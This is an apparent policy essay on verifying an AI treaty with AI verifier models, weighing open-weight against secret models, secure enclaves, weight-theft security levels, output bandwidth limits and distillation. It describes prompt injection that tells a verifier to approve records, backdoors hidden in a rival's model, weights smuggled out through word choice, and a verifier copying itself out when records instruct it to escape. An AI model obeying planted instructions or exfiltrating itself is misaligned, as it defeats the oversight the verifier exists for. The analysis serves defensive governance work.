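Unlike a stolen camera, stolen weights can be copied as many times as the thief likes, and B may not know that anything is missing. B could make up for the theft of a camera by recovering it, but recovering the hardware that held the weights doesn't remove the thief's copies.

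Simple instruments still have an encouraging record in nuclear verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear agreements, even though inspectors on American and Soviet or Russian sites mostly made simple measurements. Each of these systems followed a weaker one, which supports starting with a modest verifier and strengthening it later. However, the inspectors were mostly counting large weapons or tracking rare materials, and didn't have to decide what a few thousand messages were for.

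Testing also cannot settle how many violations a verifier should be allowed to miss. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. B's engineers can measure how often a model recognises each kind of violation, but B's government has to decide whether that rate is good enough.

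The two sides could at least agree on the measurements early. Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Their work later went into the verification system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin before a treaty exists. A and B could start by planting violations in harmless records and running simple checks and public models on them, since neither side would have to reveal a secret model.

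## Using a model that everyone already has

If B builds its verifier on an open-weight model, the AI equivalent of the Open Skies cameras, A gains nothing by stealing the weights and gets only some chips if it seizes the room. Cankaya's design copies every input onto a machine that A supplied, but that also stops mattering when the model is open-weight.

A public model is also easier for A to accept. A has good reason not to let B's secret program read A's customers' conversations, but it can study a published model for as long as it likes.

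### What the two sides share and what B keeps secret

A and B first choose a model and record the hash of its weights, so that each cluster in the room can confirm it has loaded that model. They then agree on the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use and the verdicts it may release.

B keeps its questions secret from A, because if A saw a question about groups of accounts that coordinate their posts, it would know what to avoid. But A needs to know that B isn't asking about something else, such as A's training methods. The model can check each question inside the room against an agreed list of permitted subjects before answering it. A then learns that the question was allowed, but not what it was.

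Cooperating organisations have already used secret questions successfully. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an American institute that evaluates AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave belonging to Google. Google kept its weights secret, AVERI kept its questions secret, and hardware checks let them both approve the code before either secret entered the enclave. Google had far less reason to attack that enclave than A would have.

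Questions are also much easier to leak than weights. At one kilobit per second, a 400-word question takes about 20 seconds to leak, while a large model takes years. B should assume that A will soon learn any question B has used, and write new ones for each inspection. By then, A can't alter the old records without B noticing, because B already has their hashes.

B might also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without changing its original weights. B could train one on examples of violations. But A couldn't inspect a secret adapter, and a very good one would be worth stealing as a grader. An adapter 2% the size of a model with 8 billion weights would leak in about two weeks at the same rate, so B should put nothing into the adapter that would do much harm if A had it.

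### The "auditor in a box"

A prototype called "auditor in a box", released with its code in 2026, already does much of this for commercial uses. It runs an open-weight model in a secure enclave on rented hardware. The two parties write a plan in which each step either instructs a named model or runs a short program. Both sign the plan and send their encrypted data to the enclave. The hardware signs a hash of the software it has loaded, so each party can check from outside that the enclave is running the agreed code.

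In the worked example, a user submits her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The enclave checks that the company's question is within the agreed limits, sorts the conversations, removes personal details and releases only totals.

The developers ran example plans from start to finish in a real enclave. This is good evidence that the parts work together, but not that a model's verdicts would be right when someone is trying to fool it. Nobody with a reason to break the system had tried. The public demonstration was also insecure, because anyone could sign in as both parties and read each side's data, and a restart could erase the plans. The developers say that rival governments would have to think much more carefully about weaknesses in the hardware and software.

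The design includes an appeals process that a treaty could copy. If the model wrongly flags a record, the accused party can correct an error in the data or propose a second question whose answer would show that the flag was wrong. The enclave evaluates the appeal, so the evidence never leaves it. A could use this process to answer false accusations without showing B more of its records.

A dishonest party could keep appealing until an appeal succeeded, so a public log records every failed attempt. With an open-weight model, however, the party could test its appeals privately on its own copy and file only the one that works. The log would then look like that of an honest party correcting a mistake.

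### Accuracy and speed inside an enclave

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built and measured a similar system. They ran three open-weight models on one NVIDIA H100 chip and had them answer questions about private documents, find categories that several private collections shared, and search a private database.

A model running inside an enclave can still reveal a secret in its answer. Duddu and He trained each model to resist questions designed to extract secrets. They also had a second model, from a different company, check every answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret. The table shows the results for questions about documents. Accuracy measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

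| Model | Accuracy without and with defences | Hostile questions that extracted a secret, without and with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.64, 0.62 | 100%, 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81, 0.80 | 100%, 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.73, 0.71 | 59%, 2% |

The defences lowered performance more on the task of finding shared categories, where Gemma's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The leakage figures are also minimums, because an automatic tool decided which details counted as secret, and leaks of any details it missed were not counted.

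Proving which model had run on which inputs added less than 0.2% to the running time. A model answered a question about a document in two or three seconds, the check took another 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite, if needed, took 29.4. At those speeds, one chip could process 1,500 short records in about five hours. If the agreed verdicts are only "pass" and "flag", a simple program can enforce that limit, and A and B could skip the slow checking model.

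Searching a database was much slower because the system read every record in a fixed order for each search, to hide which ones mattered. With 80 records, this took about 27 times as long as an ordinary search, and Duddu and He consider searching more than 100,000 records impractical. B can avoid the problem when it samples records at random. But if its model follows a lead from one record to another, A could guess the question by watching which files the model opens.

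These results come from models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion, according to the trade publication DesignRush. Each cluster in the room would need about 30 chips like the one in the experiment to store it at one byte per weight. The experiment also assumed that everyone trusts Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies, and it left out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Its questions were ordinary reading comprehension, so B can learn little from the scores about how well these models would recognise a disguised influence campaign.

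### Rehearsal against the public weights

The most serious drawback of a public model is that A can practise against it without limit, just as it could with stolen weights. A can train another model to adjust its records until they pass. A can also plant text in a record that tells the verifier to approve it (prompt injection). The paper on the auditor in a box points out that such attacks rarely work reliably the first time, but with a public model A can make as many attempts as it wants.

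B's best reply is to choose the model late. A has to commit to its records when the traffic passes B's network tap, but B can wait for the next good open-weight model before reading them, so A can't have practised on that model beforehand. B would also need a hash of A's manifest from the day of the traffic, or A could rewrite its explanations to suit the new model. The treaty would have to let B adopt new models without A's consent. If the treaty freezes AI progress, new models may stop arriving, and A will eventually have time to practise on all the existing ones.

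The prototype's developers suggest approving several models and picking one at random each time. Suppose there are five, and A has a disguise that fools four of them. If B picks a model at random for each record, it recognises a violation with probability 0.2, and 1,500 checks are enough when violations make up 1% of records. B could instead run all five models on 300 records, which takes the same amount of computing and exposes fewer of A's secrets. But A has all five sets of weights and can look for a disguise that fools every one. Models trained on much the same web pages probably share many blind spots.

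Secret questions work best when they concern facts that A can't easily change. A can guess that B will ask whether a message is propaganda, and prepare for hundreds of versions of that question. It is harder for A to prepare for every comparison B might make between accounts, payments and declarations, because A had to finalize them earlier. B can also use its best secret model at home to write the questions. That model never enters A's building, but it can't read A's records either.

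The developers also suggest that each side put its own secret filter in front of the public model to catch prompt injections. The filter could read records but return only a few bits. It might be a small classifier, which would be of little use to a thief except for practising attacks against it.

A can't disguise an influence campaign by filling its messages with strange text that confuses a verifier, because the messages still have to persuade people. But A could put such text in the instructions to its own AI, which voters don't see. B should therefore let its red team practise with the public weights for months before measuring the recognition rate, r. Otherwise, the test would make the verifier look better than it is.

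### Hidden behaviour in a rival's model

The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, and the best American one is much further behind the frontier. If A is China, B may have to check China with a model trained by a Chinese company, which could have hidden a back door in it. Publishing the weights lets researchers everywhere search for a back door, but nobody can show that the model has none.

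B can run models from both countries and treat a record as suspect if either one flags it. A back door in the Chinese model is then not enough to clear a Chinese record. When the Chinese model flags a Chinese record, China will find it hard to dismiss the result as American bias. A has the opposite worry, that the American model will wrongly flag records, but A can appeal and ask for human review.

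Under this arrangement, B still relies on the weaker American model whenever both models approve a record. A model from a third country would help, if that country is independent of both. Duddu and He tested a checking model from a different company than the models it supervised, but they did this to avoid biased measurements, not to guard against sabotage.

A and B could also train a model together and publish it. Once exact recomputation works for training, they could agree on the data and code beforehand, and each could recompute parts of the training to check that the other had added nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, which would be a good place to do this. But somebody could still hide a back door in the training data, where it might look like ordinary text. Joint training would also teach the weaker side some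 of the stronger side's methods, unless both used only published ones. If they did, they would be paying for a large training run to get a model about as good as those already available, though they would have a better idea of where it came from.

### Judging from behind the frontier

A public model usually trails the best closed models by some months, and it may trail A's unreleased ones by more. B can compensate by giving the model more time and better tools, asking A for explanations, and re-examining the records later. These measures help little if A's unreleased AI can invent disguises that no public model can detect and A needs only a few months to gain a decisive lead.

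### Spreading capable AI on purpose

The gap would matter less if states agreed to spread AI more evenly. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would do this by slowing research, requiring more transparency and spreading power across more companies and countries.

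*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of the project's contributors, describes a plan to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both countries can audit. Both would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same pace, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything these models did and refer anything suspicious to people. The monitoring AIs would mainly be there to stop an AI from escaping or doing harm, but they would also read a rival's records, much as B's verifier does. The public could pay an AI to search the research records and report on them.

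Plan A would share research methods but keep model weights secret. Researchers could run experiments on a model, and even fine-tune it, without seeing or copying its weights. *Introducing Plan A* describes two safeguards against theft: searches for storage drives, and network connections so slow that stealing the weights over them would take decades. The detailed plan suggests limiting the data that leaves a research site to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a thief could copy out a model the size of Kimi K3 in 32 days. For the theft to take decades, the guards would have to keep the thief from secretly using more than about 0.4% of the connection, or the models would have to be far larger.

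Wide access would reduce the gain from theft. If everyone can use a model as good as B's verifier, a thief gains nothing by using a stolen copy for ordinary work. This is particularly valuable during a slowdown, when a thief's lead could otherwise last for years. But a thief can run stolen weights on hidden chips, whereas the owner of a data centre can watch what its users do. Plan A predicts that leaked weights would greatly speed up covert projects. Wide access therefore does least to discourage theft by a state with a secret AI project, which is the state B most wants to catch.

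Plan A might also deprive B of a good public verifier. A critic points out in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan would ban further advanced open-weight models. The best public weights would then stop improving, while models in the monitored data centres would continue to improve. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work without the ban. B would have to insist on dropping the ban, or its public verifier would fall further behind each year.

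Others object that spreading AI is itself proliferation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report aimed at making openness in advanced AI possible, warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse. Sharing methods carries a similar risk, since a covert project can use them too. Plan A's designers very roughly guess that about 67% of progress in AI methods would leak under their preferred form of transparency, compared with 14% under their most secretive alternative. They accept the greater leakage because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects.

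The United States would also have to give up much of its lead, as a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in *Total research transparency would be nice*. The writer likes the idea but expects a more limited system of outside auditors. B shouldn't count on a treaty that spreads AI this widely.

The objection does not apply to a verifier built on a model that is already public, because A, the third state and the criminals can all download that model whatever B does. It applies fully if B publishes a frontier model so that no one has a reason to steal it. B would then turn a possible loss into a certain one, and everyone would benefit from it rather than one thief.

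### When to choose the public model

B should choose a public model if it still recognises at least a few violations of every type after the red team has practised against it. If r is 0.05 for the hardest type and violations make up 1% of records, B needs 6,000 checks. At the speeds that Duddu and He measured, one chip could do these in less than a day. If one in a hundred innocent records raises a false alarm, B would have about 60 to resolve. That would be a bigger burden than running the checks, so B also needs an appeals process that A will accept.

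The treaty has to let B use models released after A fixed its records, and late discovery has to be soon enough for the rule in question. B also needs at least one suitable model that A had no part in training. If these conditions are met, the case for a public model is strongest when the room is in A's territory and B can't stop A from seizing it.

If r stays near zero for one type of violation, B can still use the public model for the other types and add a secret model only if it can protect the weights well enough.

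## Judging how well the weights can be protected

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024). They interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. Each security level (SL) on the scale describes a system that should stop one of these groups and all the weaker ones. B can use the scale to judge whether a room is safe enough for a secret verifier.

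| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access logs and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, kept only on guarded servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
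| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; secure enclaves; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels therefore rest more on informed opinion than on tests. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, compares the attacker at the highest level to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

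### Where AI companies stand

Outsiders can't easily tell which level the leading companies have reached. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, found that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to check whether anyone meets RAND's levels or similar standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which is how RAND defines SL3, and that others have made no public commitment. Even a public commitment doesn't show that the protection works.

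In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues, with contributors including security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, want to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. So B should assume that SL3 is what some companies promise in late 2026 and that SL5 is still a plan.

The public record of weight theft is short, but B can't conclude much from that. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading company's closed weights, and no confirmed case has become widely known since. But intruders have broken into other systems at these companies, including Microsoft's email. National security experts told RAND that most of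 the top state attacks they knew of never became public, and skilled intruders often stay hidden for years.

### A room in the thief's own building

In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret. It warns that companies' weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A verifier model in A's data centre is an extreme case, because A owns the building, supplies the electricity and employs the police who would answer an alarm.

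If B's verifier is a frontier model, A might make stealing it a top priority, so B needs at least SL5. But the owner of the building has to carry out many SL5 measures. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with shielding against radio leaks, entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another, and at least two cleared people present at all times. B might negotiate for its own guards inside the room, but everything outside the door would still belong to A. The guards would make secret theft harder, but they couldn't stop an army, and RAND lists military takeover as a way to steal weights.

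After seizing B's chips, A could also spend years taking them apart, whereas a company that discovers an intruder in its network can cut the connection and change its passwords. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), which covers AI on devices that an attacker can hold, points out that the owner can cut a captured device off from new keys and updates but can't recall weights that somebody has already extracted.

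B would therefore want hardware that erases the weights, or their decryption key, when someone tampers with it. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to do this, but they note that the makers of current commercial chips don't design against physical attacks. In 2024, RAND recommended developing a special device for holding weights. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed a tamper-resistant "secure weight module" among the ten most important things for the field to develop.

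A treaty adds a requirement that companies don't normally face. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors can monitor everything a state's models do only if the weights stay at a few known sites and the other party can confirm that they are secure there, even against insiders. With a verifier model, both sides would want to inspect the protections, B to make sure that A's building has no hidden way in and A to make sure that B's equipment doesn't contain a transmitter. RAND's SL4 includes keeping the sensitive details of a security system secret. B couldn't fully do that, so its protections have to be effective even when A knows how they work.

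### Large weights and small verdicts

B's main advantage is that the weights are large and the verdicts are small. If a thief can get data out only through a channel of limited speed, then

time to steal the weights = size of the weights / speed of the channel

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If the gateway lets out one kilobyte a day, enough for about 170 words, stealing the weights would take a billion days, or 2.7 million years. Thiergart and colleagues would enforce such a limit in hardware because the limit works even if nobody notices the attempted theft.

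RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt normal use. That disruption would be a serious problem for a company that answers millions of customers, but not for a verifier that only has to report "pass" or "flag".

The agreed speed matters less than the fastest speed a thief could achieve through any channel, including a hidden one. A hidden channel of one kilobit per second, about the limit that Cankaya considers realistic, is more than 10,000 times as fast as one kilobyte a day.

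| Speed of the fastest channel | Frontier model (1 terabyte) | Small model (1 gigabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte a day, for agreed verdicts | 2.7 million years | 2,700 years |
| 1 kilobit a second, through a hidden channel | 250 years | 3 months |
| 1 megabyte a second, as Plan A suggests for research sites | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 1 terabyte a day, from a busy public service | 1 day | 1.4 minutes |

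The limit protects a small model much less than a large one. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. A narrow verifier may be small enough to leak in months even with the limit, so B should rely instead on the verifier being nearly useless to a thief. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could shorten a theft over a network from months to days, so B should set the limit with a wide margin.

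### What the calculation leaves out

None of these times apply if A seizes the machines. They don't apply to an insider either, because a terabyte fits on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens.

B could meet that target more easily than a company whose researchers use its models every day, since a verifier needs only a few people to install and maintain it. But those people would work in A's country, where A could watch them, bribe them or threaten their families. B could have them work in pairs and search everyone who leaves. B also has to bring in the weights whenever it installs or replaces the model. It could destroy the drives that carried them inside the room, so that nobody ever has a legitimate reason to take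 a storage device out.

Side channels are another way around the gateway. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as a chip's power use, radio emissions or timing, that reveals something about what the chip is computing. A supplies the power and owns the building, so it could take measurements that an outside attacker couldn't. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are. B can shield the racks and smooth the power supply, but it can't easily prove that no signal remains.

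A small leak can also expose the whole model. If A recorded an encrypted copy of the weights while B was delivering them, A needs only the key, which is typically 256 bits, or 32 bytes. A leak of one kilobyte a day would carry the key out of the room in 46 minutes. B therefore has to keep A from obtaining even an encrypted copy, and keep the key in hardware that never releases it. Thiergart and colleagues would put the keys in a separate part of each AI chip that the rest of the computer can't read.

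### Searching a model's answers for stolen weights

A thief who controls the machine running a model can hide pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers, for example through slight changes in word choice, and anyone who knows the encoding can later reassemble them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this.

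A language model picks each word, or part of a word, partly at random. But a program generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed, so someone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can predict most of the answer. In the method that Rinberg and colleagues propose, a separate server repeats the computation and measures how likely the model was to pick each word. If a thief hides a message in the answer, some of the choices will be unlikely ones, which this measurement can reveal. A thief can still hide data where small rounding differences make two words almost equally likely, but there are few such places.

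On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the share of the output that a thief could use to less than 0.5%, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. If a one-terabyte model sends out a terabyte a day, stealing its weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The rate of false alarms is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1% and its list of results as 0.01%, a difference that would matter to a company with millions of users.

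Rinberg and colleagues add that a theft that takes months or years may be harmless because the model could be worthless by the time the theft is complete, though this doesn't hold if a treaty has frozen AI progress.

B wouldn't need this method for one-word verdicts, since the gateway can reject anything else, but it would be useful if the verifier wrote explanations. Cankaya's later finding that repeated runs can match to the last bit suggests that B could also remove most of the remaining hiding places. However, the checking server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives B another machine to protect.

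### What secure enclaves can promise

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how an enclave keeps a model's weights from the computer's owner. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The chip also signs a hash of the enclave's software, which whoever holds the weights can check before sending them.

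This protects B unless the owner of the computer and the maker of the chip work together. A company renting computers from a cloud provider can reasonably assume that the provider and the chip maker won't, but a government can order a chip maker in its own country to help. If the United States hosts the room, it could order both Intel and NVIDIA to help. If China hosts it, those companies are unlikely to help China steal the weights, but China would have to trust American chips with its own secrets.

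Baker and colleagues already expected that attackers could break current enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues list some specific gaps. The security of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips doesn't cover physical attacks, and part of it depends on a protected area in the computer's main processor. Current designs also don't prevent someone from combining several approved operations into one that leaks data.

Enclaves are improving, though. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported them in 2024, when the technology was not yet ready for everyday use with AI models. By July 2026, according to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to run commercial models this way. Gekker and colleagues still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and real deployment. (Some of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers.)

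AVERI's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 shows how much the technology has advanced since 2024. According to MINT Research, a rehearsal by other organisations that year used GPT-2, a tiny and obsolete model, with five test questions, and the computation took just over a minute. The new test used a commercial model and safety questions that no model had seen. It ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip, and Trask and colleagues report that the enclave slowed computing by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

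Both sides can have secret code as well as secret data. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its program, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. AVERI could then approve code it couldn't fully read. A and B would need something similar if B wanted to hide how its verifier works.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google's announcement of the test, state simply that Google can't see the questions. The technical report by Trask and colleagues shows what AVERI still had to trust:

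- Google's own services signed and checked the report that proved what the enclave was running.
- Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to approved functions, because rewriting it would have taken too much work.
- Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but couldn't rebuild an identical copy to confirm that Google was using it, because each build includes private signing keys.
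- Intel and NVIDIA had to have made their chips honestly and kept the chips' secrets safe.

AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the arrangement. B couldn't accept it, because A would be in Google's position and might use any of these gaps to steal the weights. In the test, Google's weights stayed on Google's own cloud, and the guest was protecting a set of questions. B would be a guest protecting a whole model from a host that might be willing to spend a billion dollars to get it. A large verifier would also need many chips with encrypted links between them, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

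### Copying the model through its answers

AI companies already have good reason to worry about distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

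OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security. In April, the White House accused foreign actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory in September. The agencies named six Chinese companies and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about their campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, TechRadar reports. The public evidence so far comes from the accusers, and Anthropic also uses it to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But Anthropic traced some of the accounts to individual researchers, and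 other companies saw some of the same activity on their own systems.

These campaigns relied on long answers that showed the model's reasoning, code and use of tools. B's verifier can reveal much less. A verdict of "pass" or "flag" carries at most one bit, so 1,500 verdicts carry at most 188 bytes. A 400-word explanation takes about 2,400 bytes, nearly 13 times as much as all 1,500 verdicts. If A received 1,500 verdicts a month, it would need more than eight years to collect as many one-word verdicts as the number of answers DeepSeek allegedly got from Claude.

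Even short verdicts can help train another model. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria and used the grades to train its own model. A could do the same with B's verifier if it could submit whatever it wanted. B can prevent this by choosing the records itself and limiting how many it checks. A could still plant test cases in its ordinary traffic, but it couldn't know which ones B would pick.

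A will also want to know why the verifier flagged a record. If B sends a 400-word explanation for each of 15 flagged records, the explanations will total about 36 kilobytes, which would take 36 days to send at the limit of one kilobyte a day. The two states could raise the limit a little, or agree on a list of standard reasons that the verifier can cite by number. The standard reasons would reveal less about the model but might not satisfy A.

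### AI attackers and weakened cryptography

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, and it scored how feasible each attack was as of 2024. AI is now quickly making attackers more capable, so the same locks, guards and software protect against fewer of them over time.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network without human help. They succeeded in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. The network was hardened and had no deliberate weakness, so the models had to do original security research. In April, it was still news that a model could beat AISI's small, weakly defended network.

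The models had some advantages in the test. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. B's room would also offer them much less to attack than a company network does. Still, work that once needed a skilled team may now cost a few hundred dollars, so a criminal group could try attacks that RAND expected only from states. B should use as little software as possible in the room's defences and use simple fixed hardware where it can. It can also have the same models attack its own design before A does.

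A verifier this capable may itself become a danger. Thiergart and colleagues regard a model that tries to copy itself out of a secure network as a kind of insider. B's verifier would read records that A had written, and A could put instructions to escape in some of them. A weaker verifier would be less able to follow those instructions.

Cryptographic protection has also become less certain. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to finish switching to those standards by mid-2027.

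B relies on cryptography to deliver the weights, recognise genuine chips and check that A hasn't changed old records. Until B knows which algorithms are weak, it should use the newer standards for all three. Software is usually easy to update, but a chip's identity depends on secrets that the manufacturer built into it. If the chips' signing algorithm is a weak one, B may have to replace the chips.

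B can replace a weak algorithm for future deliveries, but it can't re-encrypt a copy of the weights that A has already recorded. A could keep that copy until someone finds a way to decrypt it, and if the freeze is long, the weights might still be valuable then.

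## Choosing custody to suit the capability level

The model must read A's records to judge them, so either B sends the weights to A's building or A sends the records to B's. A can record an encrypted copy of the weights only if B sends them.

In Cankaya's design, B sends the model's weights to A's site, which keeps A's secrets there but puts B's model at risk. If A sends the evidence to B instead, the model stays on machines that B guards, but A risks exposing its customers' messages, its code and whatever else the records contain. A weak verifier can be sent almost anywhere, but the more valuable the model, the less willing its maker will be to send it abroad, and the more A has to expose.

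### How much evidence would have to travel

A thief who takes B's weights gets everything the model can do, whereas A can send its evidence a little at a time. Recomputation can stay in A's building because it doesn't use any of B's models. Only the records that need judgement have to go to a strong model. A random sample of 300 records will usually include at least one violation if 1% of all records are violations, and at 400 words each the sample comes to about 720 kilobytes.

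B could reduce this further by having a public model in A's building read the sample first and forward only what it flags. But then the strong model would never receive records whose disguise gets past the public one, and catching those is the reason for having a strong model. At least some records therefore have to leave A's building unfiltered.

Even 300 records could hurt A if they include a ministry's conversations or a company's unreleased code. A also can't confirm that B has deleted them afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China, and lists leaks of sensitive information through verification among its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because they think the alternative could end in human extinction. A government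 that doesn't share this fear will tolerate fewer leaks. It may help that B also has to send records to A's model, since each side then holds some of the other's secrets.

### When a state forbids the model to leave

B's own government may not let the weights leave the country. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

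According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order required a licence for "sending or taking" the models abroad and for releasing them to foreign nationals in the United States. The essay argues that answering a foreign customer's question from an American server may not count as an export, but that transferring the weights more likely does, because anyone who can use them directly has probably received the technology itself. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, and describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

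Suppose B is the United States and A is China. Under an order like this one, B's verifier couldn't go to China without a licence. If the evidence went to the United States instead, Chinese officials could probably receive a verdict, but Chinese engineers would need a licence to examine the weights. Without one, China would have to send its secrets to a model it had never inspected.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, before lifting them, the government exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). A treaty could use the same method to approve an inspection site and its staff.

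However, a department that can grant an approval by letter can withdraw it the same way. S&P Global (2026) reported that the June order went out without a review by other agencies, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress none was required. Any state that relied on an American verifier could suddenly lose it in the middle of an inspection, so it would want the permission written into the treaty.

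The order is only indirect evidence about verifiers, because nobody was proposing to send weights to a rival. Anthropic says the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some people instead blame Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company. If sharing a model with a company in an allied country could cause such alarm, putting one in a rival's building would surely cause more. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that in October the American rules for the most capable models were still unpublished, and that it was unclear whether they prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

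### Meeting at a joint site

The weights and the evidence could also be brought together somewhere else. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a design in which A runs its AI in its own data centre, which produces hashes of the work. The records of that work and B's secret tests go to a second data centre in a neutral country. Both states inspect the hardware before use and monitor it afterwards. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. The machines compare the records with the hashes, run the tests, send the result to both states and then delete A's data in a way that both can confirm.

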